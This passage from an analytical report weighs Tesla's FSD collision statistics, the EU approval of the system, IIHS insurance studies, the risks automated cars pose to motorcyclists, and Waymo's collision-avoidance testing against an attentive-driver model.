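|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 12 | 21 | 64 | 45% | 82% |
| Main through road | 14 | 46 | 139 | 69% | 90% |
| Urban collector road | 38 | 76 | 148 | 50% | 74% |
| Local road | 60 | 100 | 206 | 40% | 71% |

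All of these differences are too large to be due to chance. FSD also had 48 to 59 percent fewer minor collisions than people driving manually with active safety features. If the comparison is fair, FSD easily meets the crash-rate floor in North America.

### Why older cars make FSD look better

Tesla argues that its cars without active safety features best match the average car on the road, since the average North American vehicle is more than 12 years old. But comparing FSD with these cars attributes benefits to FSD that drivers can get without it. On motorways, the rate is 64 for Teslas without active safety features, 21 for manually driven Teslas with them, and 12 for Teslas using FSD. Depending on the road, the gap between the two groups driven without FSD makes up about two-thirds to four-fifths of the total difference.

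The cars with active safety features had 49 to 67 percent fewer major collisions of every type. AEB cannot be the only reason for this first fall, because it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only one type of crash. Other safety features probably helped, and the cars' age and their owners' driving may also have made a difference.

Similar differences could affect the main comparison. The FSD group contains only cars with Hardware 4, a recent generation of Tesla's computer and cameras, while the manually driven group appears to include cars with older hardware. If the newer cars have better AEB, they would crash less often with or without FSD.

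### When drivers choose to use FSD

Drivers decide when to switch FSD on, and they use it more on roads where collisions are rare. Motorways accounted for 63 percent of the distance driven with FSD, but 46 percent of the distance driven manually in cars with active safety features. If the road types were combined, FSD would appear to have 61 percent fewer major collisions than manual driving with those features. If FSD had been used on the same mix of roads as manual driving, the reduction would be 48 percent. Tesla avoids the error of combining them by reporting each road type separately.

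Road type is only one influence on the results. Tesla acknowledges that the study does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that it cannot prove cause and effect. The owner's manual warns that rain, fog or direct sun can make FSD perform much worse. If drivers therefore take over in heavy rain, some of the most dangerous driving is counted in the group without FSD, which would make FSD look safer. The comparison could also be biased against FSD if people tend to use it when they are tired.

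The change from 2024 to 2025 suggests that drivers' choices do not fully explain the difference in collision rates. In 2024, FSD had 67 major collisions per 100 million miles on urban collector roads, compared with 78 for manual driving with active safety features. On local roads, the rates were 104 for FSD and 102 for manual driving. In 2025, FSD's rates fell to 38 on urban collector roads and 60 on local roads, while the rates for manual driving hardly changed.

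Careful choice of roads and weather probably doesn't fully explain FSD's advantage, because FSD had no similar advantage in 2024. A major software update at the end of that year is a more likely cause of the improvement. But the distance driven with FSD grew more than fourfold, so the drivers may have changed too. The 2024 rates are uncertain because they come from only 53 and 14 collisions. On motorways, FSD's rate did not improve.

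### Who prevented the crash

Tesla's collision rates are for FSD and its supervising driver together. They are the right measure for the crash-rate floor, because nobody may use the system without a driver, but they cannot show whether the software alone would avoid a collision that AEB avoids.

Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities give some idea of how much the software depends on the driver. The company counted each encounter with a junction, crossing or other road feature as a test, which FSD failed if the safety driver had to take over. FSD passed 99 percent of about 233,000 tests, and Tesla considered none of the failures safety-critical. But each drive included hundreds of tests, so the cars still failed about 2,270 of them over about 23,000 km, or one every 10 km. Takeovers may have been rarer than that, since one takeover could cause more than one failure.

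Takeovers also make crashes harder to attribute. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. Without such a rule, a crash would count as manual if the driver grabbed the wheel just before impact. Five seconds is long enough for most emergencies, since a car at 100 km/h travels 139 metres in that time. But if FSD drove into the wrong lane and the driver crashed ten seconds after taking over, the rule would not count the crash against FSD.

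These missed cases would have to be common to change the overall result. If 100 major collisions moved from the manual-driving group to FSD, FSD's rate would rise by 26 percent and the manual-driving rate would fall by less than 1 percent. FSD would still have about a third fewer major collisions after adjustment for road type.

The definition of a collision is a more serious weakness when judging the safety of people outside the car. If no restraint fires, Tesla counts a collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. The impact itself would slow a two-tonne car travelling at 50 km/h by only about 6.5 km/h if it hit a stationary motorcycle and rider weighing 300 kg together, and by about 2 km/h if it hit a pedestrian. Neither crash would count unless a restraint fired, so these rates are poor evidence that FSD protects motorcyclists or pedestrians as well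 as AEB does.

### What fewer AEB activations mean

Tesla also found that AEB activated 74 to 84 percent less often per mile with FSD on than when people drove manually. Tesla interprets this as fewer near-crashes, which is partly reasonable, because AEB should activate less often if FSD keeps a longer following distance and detects hazards earlier.

But AEB can also stay inactive because the driver braked first or because the system missed the danger. AEB never braked in either BlueCruise crash, so those drives would look uneventful in a count of activations. Because activations can fall for good or bad reasons, the count needs to be read alongside crash data.

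In Tesla's own data, local roads had the largest reduction in AEB activations with FSD, 84 percent, but the smallest reduction in major collisions, 40 percent. Across all roads, AEB activated about 91 times per collision when people drove manually with active safety features, and about 44 times per collision with FSD. Many activations during manual driving may have occurred when the driver was braking late but would have stopped in time.

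A separate study of lane changes compares more similar cars, because it includes only Hardware 4 Teslas whose owners had enabled FSD. When FSD was driving, AEB activated 82 percent less often per lane change on motorways and 79 percent less often on other roads. Newer hardware therefore probably does not explain the fall in activations.

In the same study, FSD had eight minor collisions in 163 million motorway lane changes, while people driving by hand had 528 in 106 million. That 99 percent reduction looks too good, while the reduction in minor collisions for motorway driving as a whole was 52 percent. The most likely explanation is that FSD and human drivers change lanes in different circumstances. A supervising driver can also cancel a lane change that looks risky.

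The European figures for AEB activations are weaker. They compare ordinary customers driving by hand with Tesla's trained test drivers using FSD. On local roads, FSD had 683 activations per million miles, slightly more than the customers' 654. The FSD rate is based on only 37 activations, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. Tesla's summary gives reductions of 77 to 97 percent in Europe, but that range excludes local roads. Tesla's statistical model estimates a 70 percent reduction on urban collector roads.

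### Does the American evidence apply to Europe?

Tesla's test drivers covered about a million miles in Europe with FSD on and had no collision that the company attributed to the system. That distance is too short to show much. European customers driving by hand with active safety features would average only about 0.25 major collisions over the same distance, and would have a 78 percent chance of having none.

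The collision data for customers using FSD all come from North America, where driving is more dangerous than in Europe. European customers driving by hand with active safety features had 38 to 45 percent fewer major collisions per mile than North American ones. On motorways, their rate was the same as FSD's in North America, and on local roads the difference could have been due to chance. Because roads and traffic differ between the two regions, these figures don't show whether FSD would reduce collisions on European motorways, or by how much.

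The software differs too. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, states that the American version of FSD is "NOT comparable to the FSD Supervised version in the EU". Good American results could still be a reason to expect good European ones, but they do not directly measure the product Europeans use.

In addition to considering the collision data, RDW examined and tested FSD for more than a year and a half, on its track and on public roads, before approving it for use in the Netherlands. It concluded that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety. It also considers FSD safer than other driver assistance systems because of its strict driver monitoring. Neither conclusion shows whether FSD is safer than a good car with AEB alone, because a system can be safer than other driver assistance and still do no better than such a car.

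Doubts about the driver monitoring would weaken RDW's argument. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that an American congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring works, and that Tesla asked to keep the European safety file sealed. Tesla's evidence includes a study in which drivers using FSD on North American motorways had 67 percent fewer "fatigue events" per mile than people driving by hand. The same monitoring system detected those events, so if it fails to recognise sleeping drivers, the result could be too favourable.

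### The European approval

The Netherlands approved the system in April 2026, and nearly a dozen countries have since approved it nationally, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). Italy's support in November brought the total to 12 of the EU's 27 member states, three short of what Tesla needs (Prior, 2026, *Foreign Policy Journal*). Germany's transport minister also supports fast approval across the EU, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). Motorcyclists' groups are among those who object.

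EU-wide approval requires a vote of member states in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. The committee has discussed the system twice without voting. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote. Until then, the system is legal only in the countries that have approved it themselves.

The system has also changed since the Dutch approval. Tesla now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, because regulators were concerned about the old name. In November, RDW approved lowering the margin by which the system may exceed the speed limit from 50 percent to 10 percent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Lower speeds should make crashes less likely and less severe. They also make the European system even less like the one in Tesla's collision data.

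### Insurance claims for Nissans and BMWs

IIHS and its partner organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), compare cars that have supervised automation with similar cars that have only AEB or other crash avoidance features. They count all crashes or claims, whether or not the automation was on, so they do not have to decide who was driving in the last few seconds before a crash. This also keeps the automation from looking better because drivers take over in difficult conditions. However, any benefit is harder to detect, because drivers use the automation for only part of their journeys.

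In 2021, HLDI studied insurance claims for damage that a driver causes to other people's vehicles and property. IIHS summarises the changes, compared with cars without the features:

| Cars | AEB and collision warning | With adaptive cruise control added | With supervised automation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, 2017–19 | 8% fewer claims | No further benefit | No further benefit |
| BMW and Mini, 2013–17 | 13% fewer claims | 25% fewer claims | No further benefit |

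The BMWs with cruise control also had better AEB, which could account for the whole apparent safety benefit of cruise control. Cicchino (2024) explains in *Convenience or safety system?* that these cars used both radar and a camera for AEB, while cars without cruise control used only radar. On some models, the radar-only system worked only up to 35 mph (56 km/h), while the other worked at any speed.

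Insurance claims also include many minor bumps in car parks, where drivers seldom use supervised automation, and the data do not show what type of road a car was on. These claims could therefore mask a real benefit on motorways.

### Did the automation prevent the crashes?

Cicchino used police reports from 17 American states between 2013 and 2022. She counted only rear-end and lane departure crashes, the two types that the automation was most likely to prevent. She compared crashes on motorways with crashes on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where people use the automation much less. If the automation itself prevented crashes, the benefit should appear mainly on motorways.

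The table gives the difference between Nissan Rogues with supervised automation and Rogues with only the corresponding crash avoidance feature. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Type of crash | Compared with | Motorways | Slow roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | AEB alone | 26% fewer (0–45%) | 43% fewer (20–59%) |
| Lane departure | Lane departure prevention alone | 25% fewer (0–44%) | 31% fewer (7–49%) |

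Cars with the automation had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways. But the difference was at least as large on slow roads, so something other than the automation was probably responsible.

Headlights may explain part of the difference in crashes. The difference in lane departure crashes on motorways was larger in the dark, and Rogues with the automation were more likely to have good headlights. Headlights are a less convincing explanation for the difference in rear-end crashes, because the car ahead has its own lights. Drivers who paid extra for the automation may also have been more careful.

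Low use of such systems is another reason for doubt. Cicchino cites a study in which Volvo drivers had similar automation on for an average of 8 to 20 percent of their motorway distance, depending on the version. If Nissan drivers used theirs as little, and crashes were spread evenly over the distance driven, preventing every motorway rear-end crash while the system was on would have reduced the total by at most about 20 percent, so the system could not have prevented 26 percent of them.

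However, the results do not rule out a benefit from the automation. Cicchino knew how far each group drove in total, but not how far it drove on each type of road. Buyers of the automation may have done more of their driving on motorways and less on slow roads. The results would then overstate the automation's benefit on slow roads and understate it on motorways.

The evidence of a benefit was no clearer for the BMWs. Those with supervised automation had 11 percent fewer lane departure crashes on motorways than those with lane departure prevention alone, but the interval ran from 32 percent fewer to 17 percent more. Cicchino did not compare their rear-end crashes because their AEB differed. She also cites an earlier study of General Motors cars that found no meaningful difference in crash risk between cars with and without Super Cruise, the company's hands-free system.

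### Reconciling Tesla's results with the IIHS studies

The systems in the IIHS studies were very different from Tesla's FSD, so the studies do not refute Tesla's figures. The Nissans and BMWs had early designs meant mainly for motorways. In 2021, only 6 percent of police-reported American crashes were rear-end or unintentional lane departure crashes on interstate motorways. A driver who used the automation for half of that driving could avoid at most about 3 percent of all crashes, even if it worked perfectly. FSD also drives in towns, where crashes are more frequent, so it has more opportunity to prevent them.

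But the Nissan results show how easily a difference between cars or owners can look like a benefit of automation. Tesla could guard against this by comparing all the driving of Hardware 4 cars with and without access to FSD, including driving with FSD off. If FSD halves major collisions while it is on and owners use it for 30 percent of their driving, the cars with access should have about 15 percent fewer major collisions overall. Giving access to randomly selected owners would strengthen the comparison, because careful drivers would be equally likely to be in either group.

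HLDI's more recent research concerns crash avoidance features rather than supervised automation. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports on insurance claims for Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. Cars with only AEB and collision warning had 13 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property than cars without these features. The reduction was 39 percent for cars with the most complete package, which included adaptive cruise control but no system that continuously keeps the car centred in its lane.

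The largest additional gains came when Mazda introduced AEB that detects pedestrians and works in reverse. The newer packages also improved the original AEB. Supervised automation that only matches the AEB of a 2015 car may therefore protect its driver less well than a 2023 car without such automation.

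## Motorcyclists and cars that drive themselves

Neither the Dutch track test of supervised automation nor Tesla's collision figures show whether a car that drives itself protects a motorcyclist as well as AEB does. The test used only a dummy car, and Tesla's figures omit most motorcycle collisions in which no airbag deploys. Riders' organisations have asked about this since July 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's older supervised system, hit a motorcyclist from behind in Norway. Several American riders have since died in similar crashes. Track tests confirm that motorcycles are harder for cars to detect, but the crash records are too limited to show whether automation adds to the danger.

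### Why cars miss motorcycles

A motorcycle and its rider are about 0.8 metres wide, less than half the width of a car. In a camera image, a motorcycle 50 metres away looks as narrow as a car 112 metres away, so the software has fewer pixels for identifying it and measuring its approach.

Radar has a similar problem. The strength of an echo depends on the object's radar cross-section, a measure of how much of the signal it reflects back, and falls with the fourth power of its distance:

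echo strength ∝ radar cross-section ÷ distance⁴

If a motorcycle has a tenth of a car's radar cross-section, its echo is as strong as the car's at 56 percent of the distance, so a radar that detects the car at 150 metres would detect the motorcycle at 84 metres. That is still far enough to stop from 100 km/h, so a weak echo alone should rarely cause a crash. The weak echo matters more when a guard rail or a lorry in the next lane returns a much stronger one from nearly the same direction.

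Motorcyclists also ride to one side of the lane, for example to see past the vehicle ahead. A car's software has to ignore objects beside its path so that it doesn't brake for traffic in the next lane. A rider near the lane marking can therefore fall outside the strip the software monitors.

At night, a camera may see little of a motorcycle except its tail lamps. If the software judges distance from the spacing of two lamps, a motorcycle with lamps 0.2 metres apart could pass for a car with lamps 1.4 metres apart, seven times as far away. A rider 30 metres ahead would seem to be 210 metres away. This remains a hypothesis, and good software should recover from the mistake, because it can also calculate time to collision from how quickly the lamps move apart in the image. That calculation gives the right answer even if the assumed spacing is wrong.

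Even a short delay in braking can injure a motorcyclist. With the brakes assumed earlier, a car travelling at 70 km/h must start braking about 26 metres from a stationary motorcyclist to avoid a collision. If the software takes 0.1 seconds too long to confirm the motorcycle, the car hits it at 21 km/h. A delay of 0.3 seconds raises the impact speed to 37 km/h, and 0.5 seconds raises it to 48 km/h. In the IIHS tests, the Toyota RAV4 stopped for a car from 70 km/h but hit the motorcycle at 22 km/h. A delay of only about 0.1 seconds would produce that impact speed.

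If the rider is moving, the car needs far less room to brake. But even an impact that would only dent a car's bumper can knock a rider off. The rider then hits the road at the motorcycle's speed, which can be fatal on a motorway.

### The Dutch tests of 2017

After the Norwegian crash, three riders' organisations took their concerns to RDW, the authority that had approved Tesla's cars for Europe. RDW responded with a test programme. *Adaptive Cruise Control & Motorcycle Recognition* (Westerband, 2018) describes six days of testing in November and December 2017. The six cars, from model years 2012 to 2017, included a Tesla Model S. They approached motorcycles ridden by people, so the drivers braked themselves whenever cruise control failed to respond.

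In one scenario, the test cars approached a slower vehicle that was in the middle of the lane. They began to slow later for a motorcycle than for a car in 38 of 55 speed combinations. The Tesla did so in 12 of 13 and the Hyundai Ioniq in two of seven. The team ran many of these combinations only once.

In another test, the motorcyclist rode in different parts of a 4-metre lane. All six cars failed at least once to detect or keep following a rider more than 1.2 metres from the centre. The Jeep Grand Cherokee did not react in seven of eight runs with the rider on the right.

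These failures are less damning than they sound. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of its lane would overlap a rider 1.2 metres from the centre by only about 10 centimetres, and would narrowly miss a rider slightly further out. AEB might reasonably not brake then, though cruise control should have kept its distance. Dutch lanes are 2.75 to 3.5 metres wide, narrower than the test lane, so fewer riders would be that far from the centre. Westerband calls the study "indicative", which is fair because it included so few runs.

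An American experiment from 2016 is more worrying because the motorcycle was directly in the car's path. John Lenkeit, an engineer who tested cars for NHTSA, tried more than half a dozen cars with his own Honda motorcycle as the target. Common Tread's *Highly automated vehicles and motorcycles, part one* (2017) reports that forward collision warning failed about 40 percent of the time with the motorcycle as the target and about 4 percent with a Honda Accord. Most of the failures occurred when the motorcycle was stationary.

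All these cars are now at least nine years old, so the results say little about cars on sale today.

### What newer tests show

NHTSA has since tested the AEB of four recent cars with dummy motorcycles. In *An Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Automatic Emergency Brake System Responses*, Forkenbrock, Zeits and colleagues (2026) used two makes of dummy, placed either in the middle of the car's path or a quarter of the car's width to one side. Nobody touched the brake pedal, and cruise control was off. The table shows the speeds at which each car avoided the motorcycle in every run.

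| Car | Forward sensors | Stationary motorcycle (tested from 10 km/h) | Motorcycle moving at 20 km/h (tested from 40 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Toyota Corolla | Camera and radar | 10–70 km/h | 40–80 km/h |
| 2024 Subaru Crosstrek | Cameras | 20–60 km/h | 40–80 km/h |
| 2024 Cadillac Lyriq | Camera and radar | 20–50 km/h | 40–80 km/h |
| 2024 Tesla Model 3 | Cameras | 10–20 km/h | 40–60 km/h |

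Three of the four cars did well. The Lyriq did better than the table suggests because it also avoided the stationary motorcycle in most runs at 60 to 80 km/h. The Model 3 hit the stationary motorcycle in seven of ten runs at 30 km/h and in both runs at 40 km/h, after which the team stopped that test. Its lack of radar may have contributed to the collisions, but the Crosstrek also uses only cameras and did far better, so radar is not essential for this task in daylight.

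A motorcycle that braked in front of the car was harder to avoid, and all four cars hit it in some runs. Most strangely, when the Corolla followed 40 metres behind at 50 km/h, it avoided one make of dummy in all 20 runs but hit the other in five of 16, each time at more than 47 km/h. Forkenbrock and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two dummies across the four cars and could not explain such results. AEB can evidently stop well for a motorcycle in one situation and barely slow the car in another, so a few successful runs are weak evidence that it will work on the road.

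The tests did not involve Tesla's FSD (Supervised), which may detect motorcycles better than the car's AEB does. As with the Mazda in the IIHS tests, the performance of the car's own AEB is too low a minimum standard for automated driving around motorcycles. To match the Corolla, FSD would have to stop from 70 km/h.

NHTSA also ran every test in daylight and good weather, and Euro NCAP gives very little credit for detecting motorcyclists in the dark. How well AEB detects motorcycles at night is therefore largely untested.

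### What is known about the crashes

The table lists what is publicly known about five crashes between Teslas and motorcyclists. In the first four, the car hit the motorcycle from behind.

| Crash | Automation | Driver | Did AEB brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Drammen, Norway, 27 July 2016 | Autopilot | Not paying enough attention | Not reported |
| Riverside, California, 7 July 2022 | Under investigation in August 2022 | Not reported | Not reported |
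| Draper, Utah, 24 July 2022 | Autopilot, according to the driver | Did not see the rider | Not reported |
| Near Seattle, Washington, April 2024 | FSD | Looking at a phone | Not reported |
| Moraine, Ohio, 23 July 2025 | Autopilot or FSD | Not reported | Not reported |

The Norwegian rider survived with serious injuries. Common Tread's *Study* (2018) blames both the car, which failed to sense her, and the driver, who had stopped paying attention despite Tesla's warnings. ITS International adds that two other cars were involved.

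The crashes in Riverside, California, and Draper, Utah, both happened before dawn in carpool lanes. Kotoski (2022), writing for the American Motorcyclist Association, reports that the Draper driver told police Autopilot was on, and that NHTSA opened a special investigation two days later. For the Riverside crash, Insurance Journal (2022) reports only that the California Highway Patrol was still investigating whether Autopilot was on. NHTSA was also looking into more than 750 complaints of the opposite problem, Teslas braking for no reason.

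NHTSA's broader investigation of Autopilot focused on drivers' attention. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 that covered every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla had concluded that Autopilot's controls might, in some circumstances, be insufficient for a system that a driver must constantly supervise. Better driver monitoring would help motorcyclists, but it would not improve a car's ability to detect them.

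The crash near Seattle is the clearest case involving FSD because investigators did not have to rely on the driver's word. Krisher (2024) reports that authorities determined that the system was in use when the car hit and killed the rider. The driver admitted looking at his phone, and the software failed to prevent a crash that an attentive driver would probably have avoided. It is unknown whether AEB alone would have prevented the crash, because nobody has reported whether it detected the motorcycle or tried to brake.

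In Norway, Utah and Washington, the driver was responsible for watching the road whichever system was on. That settles much of the question of legal fault, but not whether the car should have stopped.

### Why Moraine proves less

The Moraine crash killed Leonidas Davis, 55, who was riding a three-wheeled motorcycle. Local news reports described the other vehicle only as a sedan. Electrek's *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla’s own data confirms* matched the crash to a report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA about a 2024 Model X. The match is convincing because the place, month and type of crash agreed, the times were within minutes of each other, and Moraine had no other fatal motorcycle crash that month.

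Tesla's report gives a speed of 49 mph (79 km/h) before the crash and lists the automation as "Verified Engaged". Tesla redacted the system's name, the software version and the description of what happened. Carmakers must report a crash if such a system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so the report does not prove that the automation was still driving at impact.

Electrek says that the crash fits a pattern of Teslas hitting motorcyclists. The connection is weak, because this crash happened at a junction. *OH Tesla Kills One Motorcyclist in Redacted Head-on Crash*, a blog post on flyingpenguin, quotes a local report that police described the collision as head-on. If so, one vehicle may have turned or strayed into the other's path. The police had not announced a cause. At 79 km/h, a car's full braking distance is about as far as it travels in a second and a half at that speed.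 If the three-wheeler entered the car's path later than that, AEB could not have stopped the car in time. A three-wheeler is also wider than an ordinary motorcycle, so the crash is poor evidence about detecting narrow outlines.

Tesla could clear up much of this. According to Electrek, the company told NHTSA that it has video, vehicle data and the police report. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had redacted the description in 99.9 percent of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of theirs. Tesla says the redacted material is confidential business information. That is a reasonable argument for withholding software details, but a much weaker one for withholding whether the car braked.

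### Why a count of deaths is not enough

FEMA cites an analysis by the website FuelArc of five fatal American crashes between Teslas and motorcyclists. In four of them, the car hit the motorcycle from behind, which is consistent with a detection problem. But showing that automation does worse than AEB would require comparing deaths per mile with the automation on to deaths per mile in similar cars that people drive themselves with AEB on.

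Rear-end crashes kill about 200 American motorcyclists a year, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles, so there is roughly one such death for every 16 billion miles. Four deaths would match that average if Tesla's automation had driven 64 billion miles, but would be four times the average if it had driven 16 billion. AEB prevents about 40 percent of rear-end crashes with motorcycles, so a fair comparison with cars that have AEB would be stricter than one with the average car.

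Even with the distance driven, deaths are too rare to show quickly whether the system is safer or more dangerous. In Tesla's North American study, FSD drove 1.9 billion miles in ten months. At the average rate, we would expect 0.12 motorcyclist deaths in rear-end crashes over that distance. One death would therefore be weak evidence of extra danger, since it had about an 11 percent chance of happening anyway, and no deaths would be weak evidence of safety.

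The total number of reported crashes has the same limitation. Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of the industry's reports of crashes with supervised automation. Lambert, a critic of the company, accepts that this is not necessarily a problem, because he believes Teslas also drive the most miles with such systems on.

### What riders want, and what RDW and Tesla say

FEMA and two Dutch riders' organisations wrote to RDW in 2016. According to ITS International, they demanded that Europe keep cars off its roads until their makers had properly tested them with every kind of two-wheeler, including motorcycles. The American Motorcyclist Association has also pressed for developers and regulators to take motorcycles into account in automated driving.

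FEMA set out more detailed conditions in November 2025, when Tesla was seeking Dutch approval for FSD. Besides a fallback that always works, it wants reliable detection of motorcycles in all light, traffic and weather, strict driver monitoring, and independently verified safety data that include near misses with motorcyclists. It also expected RDW to test "all possible scenarios that include motorcycles". No authority could test every scenario, and no human driver or AEB system could perform perfectly. The safety data would be much easier to provide and would help to judge whether the other conditions are met.

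Tesla announced that month that RDW had committed to approving FSD in February 2026. RDW replied that it expected Tesla to demonstrate in February that the system met the requirements, and that it would approve the system only if Tesla showed convincingly that it was safe. RDW approved it on 10 April, according to Teslarati.

After questions in the Dutch parliament in June, RDW described its work in more detail. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy towns and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD and checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its data. Tesla must now report on the system every month instead of every year.

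That is a substantial programme, but the explanation does not mention motorcycles. RDW may well have tested with them, since it has known about the problem since 2016. It says commercial confidentiality prevents it from sharing some information, but disclosing how many runs involved a motorcycle, and how many the car failed, would reveal little about Tesla's software.

RDW also reports that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres since the approval "without any relevant incidents". If that means no major collisions, it is encouraging, because European customers driving Teslas by hand would have about four over the same distance. But this is almost no evidence about the risk to motorcyclists, because American drivers travel about a thousand times as far for each rider they kill in a rear-end crash.

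Tesla defends FSD by citing its lower overall collision rates and the driver's duty to supervise. Neither argument settles whether FSD is safe for motorcyclists. A system can reduce collisions with cars and still fail to detect motorcycles, and the driver's duty to watch the road does not protect a rider when the driver fails to do so.

### The data that would settle the question

Waiting for enough deaths would take far too long. At the average rate, even ten deaths of riders in rear-end crashes would take 160 billion miles, or about 70 years at the pace at which North American customers used FSD in 2025. A useful comparison would have to include injuries and minor collisions. For FSD, it would need:

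- the distance driven with FSD on, and by hand with AEB on, in cars with the same hardware, separated by type of road and by day and night
- every collision with a motorcyclist in both groups, whether or not an airbag fired
- for each collision, when the car first detected the motorcycle, whether the automation or AEB braked, and what the driver was doing

Tesla already records much of this. Waymo publishes crash figures and distance driven for its driverless cars, including figures for motorcyclists, so commercial secrecy need not prevent publication.

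Track tests could answer part of the question much sooner. NHTSA or RDW could repeat the 2026 motorcycle tests in the same Tesla with FSD off and on, then add runs at night and with the motorcycle near the edge of the lane. The testers would need to record which system applied the brakes and compare the results with those of the Corolla and the Model 3's own AEB.

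## Waymo compared with an attentive driver and with newer cars

Waymo carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel to take over in an emergency, though remote staff can advise a car in a confusing situation. Its crash record therefore reflects the software's ability more directly than Tesla's, which also depends on a supervising driver. Waymo also publishes the number of injury crashes with motorcyclists, whether or not an airbag fired, a figure that is missing for Tesla.

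Before starting driverless service in a new area, Waymo tests whether its software can avoid crashes that other people would cause, for example by running a red light. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests for San Francisco and central Phoenix, where the cars drove on streets with speed limits of up to 30 mph (48 km/h). The software had to do at least as well as a model of an attentive driver.

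### Where the scenarios come from

Kusano and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, listed possible conflicts by combining types of road user, positions, manoeuvres and traffic signals. They checked the list against national crash databases and recordings of crashes and near-crashes, which also gave them realistic speeds.

The team reused many scenarios from Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo already ran driverless taxis, and added others for dense city streets. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler, so the team staged scenarios in which people broke out of a crowd into the car's path. Other new scenarios included scooter riders suddenly leaving a crosswalk.

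The team recorded most scenarios on a test track, using real vehicles or dummies, and replayed the sensor data in a simulator that runs the car's own software, where they could change the speed or position of the other road users to make a crash more likely. They also repeated about 70 scenarios on the track, and the simulator produced at least as many collisions as the real car. This supports the simulated results for pedestrians and cyclists more than those for fast vehicles, because the track runs used only soft targets that a car can safely hit.

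Road testing showed that the collection had gaps. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over, and the existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them. Many of these involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways unexpectedly. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but the collection probably still has gaps, since it had missed a quarter of these cases.

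### The model of an attentive driver

Waymo's NIEON model ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict") represents a driver who is sober and looking at the danger when it arises. Nobody drives like that all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away, for example to adjust the controls.

NIEON still needs time to react. Waymo's researchers fitted its response time to data from real drivers who had their eyes on the road. Drivers react sooner to a danger that appears suddenly than to one that develops gradually, so the model uses the ramp-up time, which runs from the start of the surprising event until the danger is fully apparent:

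response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Waymo makes the test stricter by lowering the intercept, which is much like choosing a quicker driver. It uses a lower intercept for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles because collisions with them are more likely to cause severe injuries. Motorcyclists apparently count as vehicles, so the higher intercept probably applies to them, although they are also exposed.

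Once NIEON has reacted, Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best. This makes NIEON somewhat better than a real driver, who would have to choose without knowing the outcome.

### A pedestrian behind a truck

In one of the San Francisco scenarios, a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked truck. Suppose the car is travelling at 40 km/h and the pedestrian starts to appear 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car is 16.7 metres away. The table assumes a ramp-up time of 0.4 seconds, the same brakes as earlier, invented response times and a slope of 1.

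| Driver | Response time | Braking starts before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIEON, intercept of 0.4 seconds | 0.8 s | 0.7 s | 20 km/h |
| NIEON, intercept of 0.6 seconds | 1.0 s | 0.5 s | 30 km/h |
| Quick software | 0.6 s | 0.9 s | No collision |
| Slow software | 0.9 s | 0.6 s | 26 km/h |

Swerving would probably not help NIEON, because a driver needs about a second to steer clear. With the stricter intercept, NIEON has one collision and the quick software has none. The slow software also has one, but it hits the pedestrian harder than NIEON does.

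Waymo's other measure, the number of serious injury events, can show such differences. A collision with an adult pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist counts as one if the estimated risk of serious injury is at least 10 percent. The threshold is 5 percent for collisions between vehicles and 1.5 percent for child pedestrians.

### The pass rule and the results

The San Francisco and Phoenix evaluation had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 percent of them with pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups of similar conflicts, with an average of about 370 in each. To pass, the software must in every group have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than NIEON. It must also do at least as well as NIEON across all vehicle scenarios combined and across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. The software can therefore do worse than NIEON in some scenarios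 if it does better in others in the same group, but good results with cars cannot compensate for poor results with pedestrians.

The software passed, but Kusano and colleagues give no collision counts, so the margin is unknown. When they repeated the evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision results for a group usually varied by no more than 1.5 percent of its scenarios, so a very narrow pass could be due to chance.

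The Verge reports that in a separate Waymo study of simulated crashes, NIEON avoided 62.5 percent of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75 percent. NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent and the software by 93 percent. The simulations reconstructed real fatal crashes, so there may have been few of them. If there were 16, for example, the software avoided only two more than NIEON.

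These tests don't cover sensor failures, conflicts that the Waymo car starts, or later collisions, such as when another driver runs into a Waymo car that has braked hard. Waymo assesses these risks with other methods, including hazard analysis and large-scale simulations of ordinary driving.

### Why Waymo did not use AEB as the benchmark

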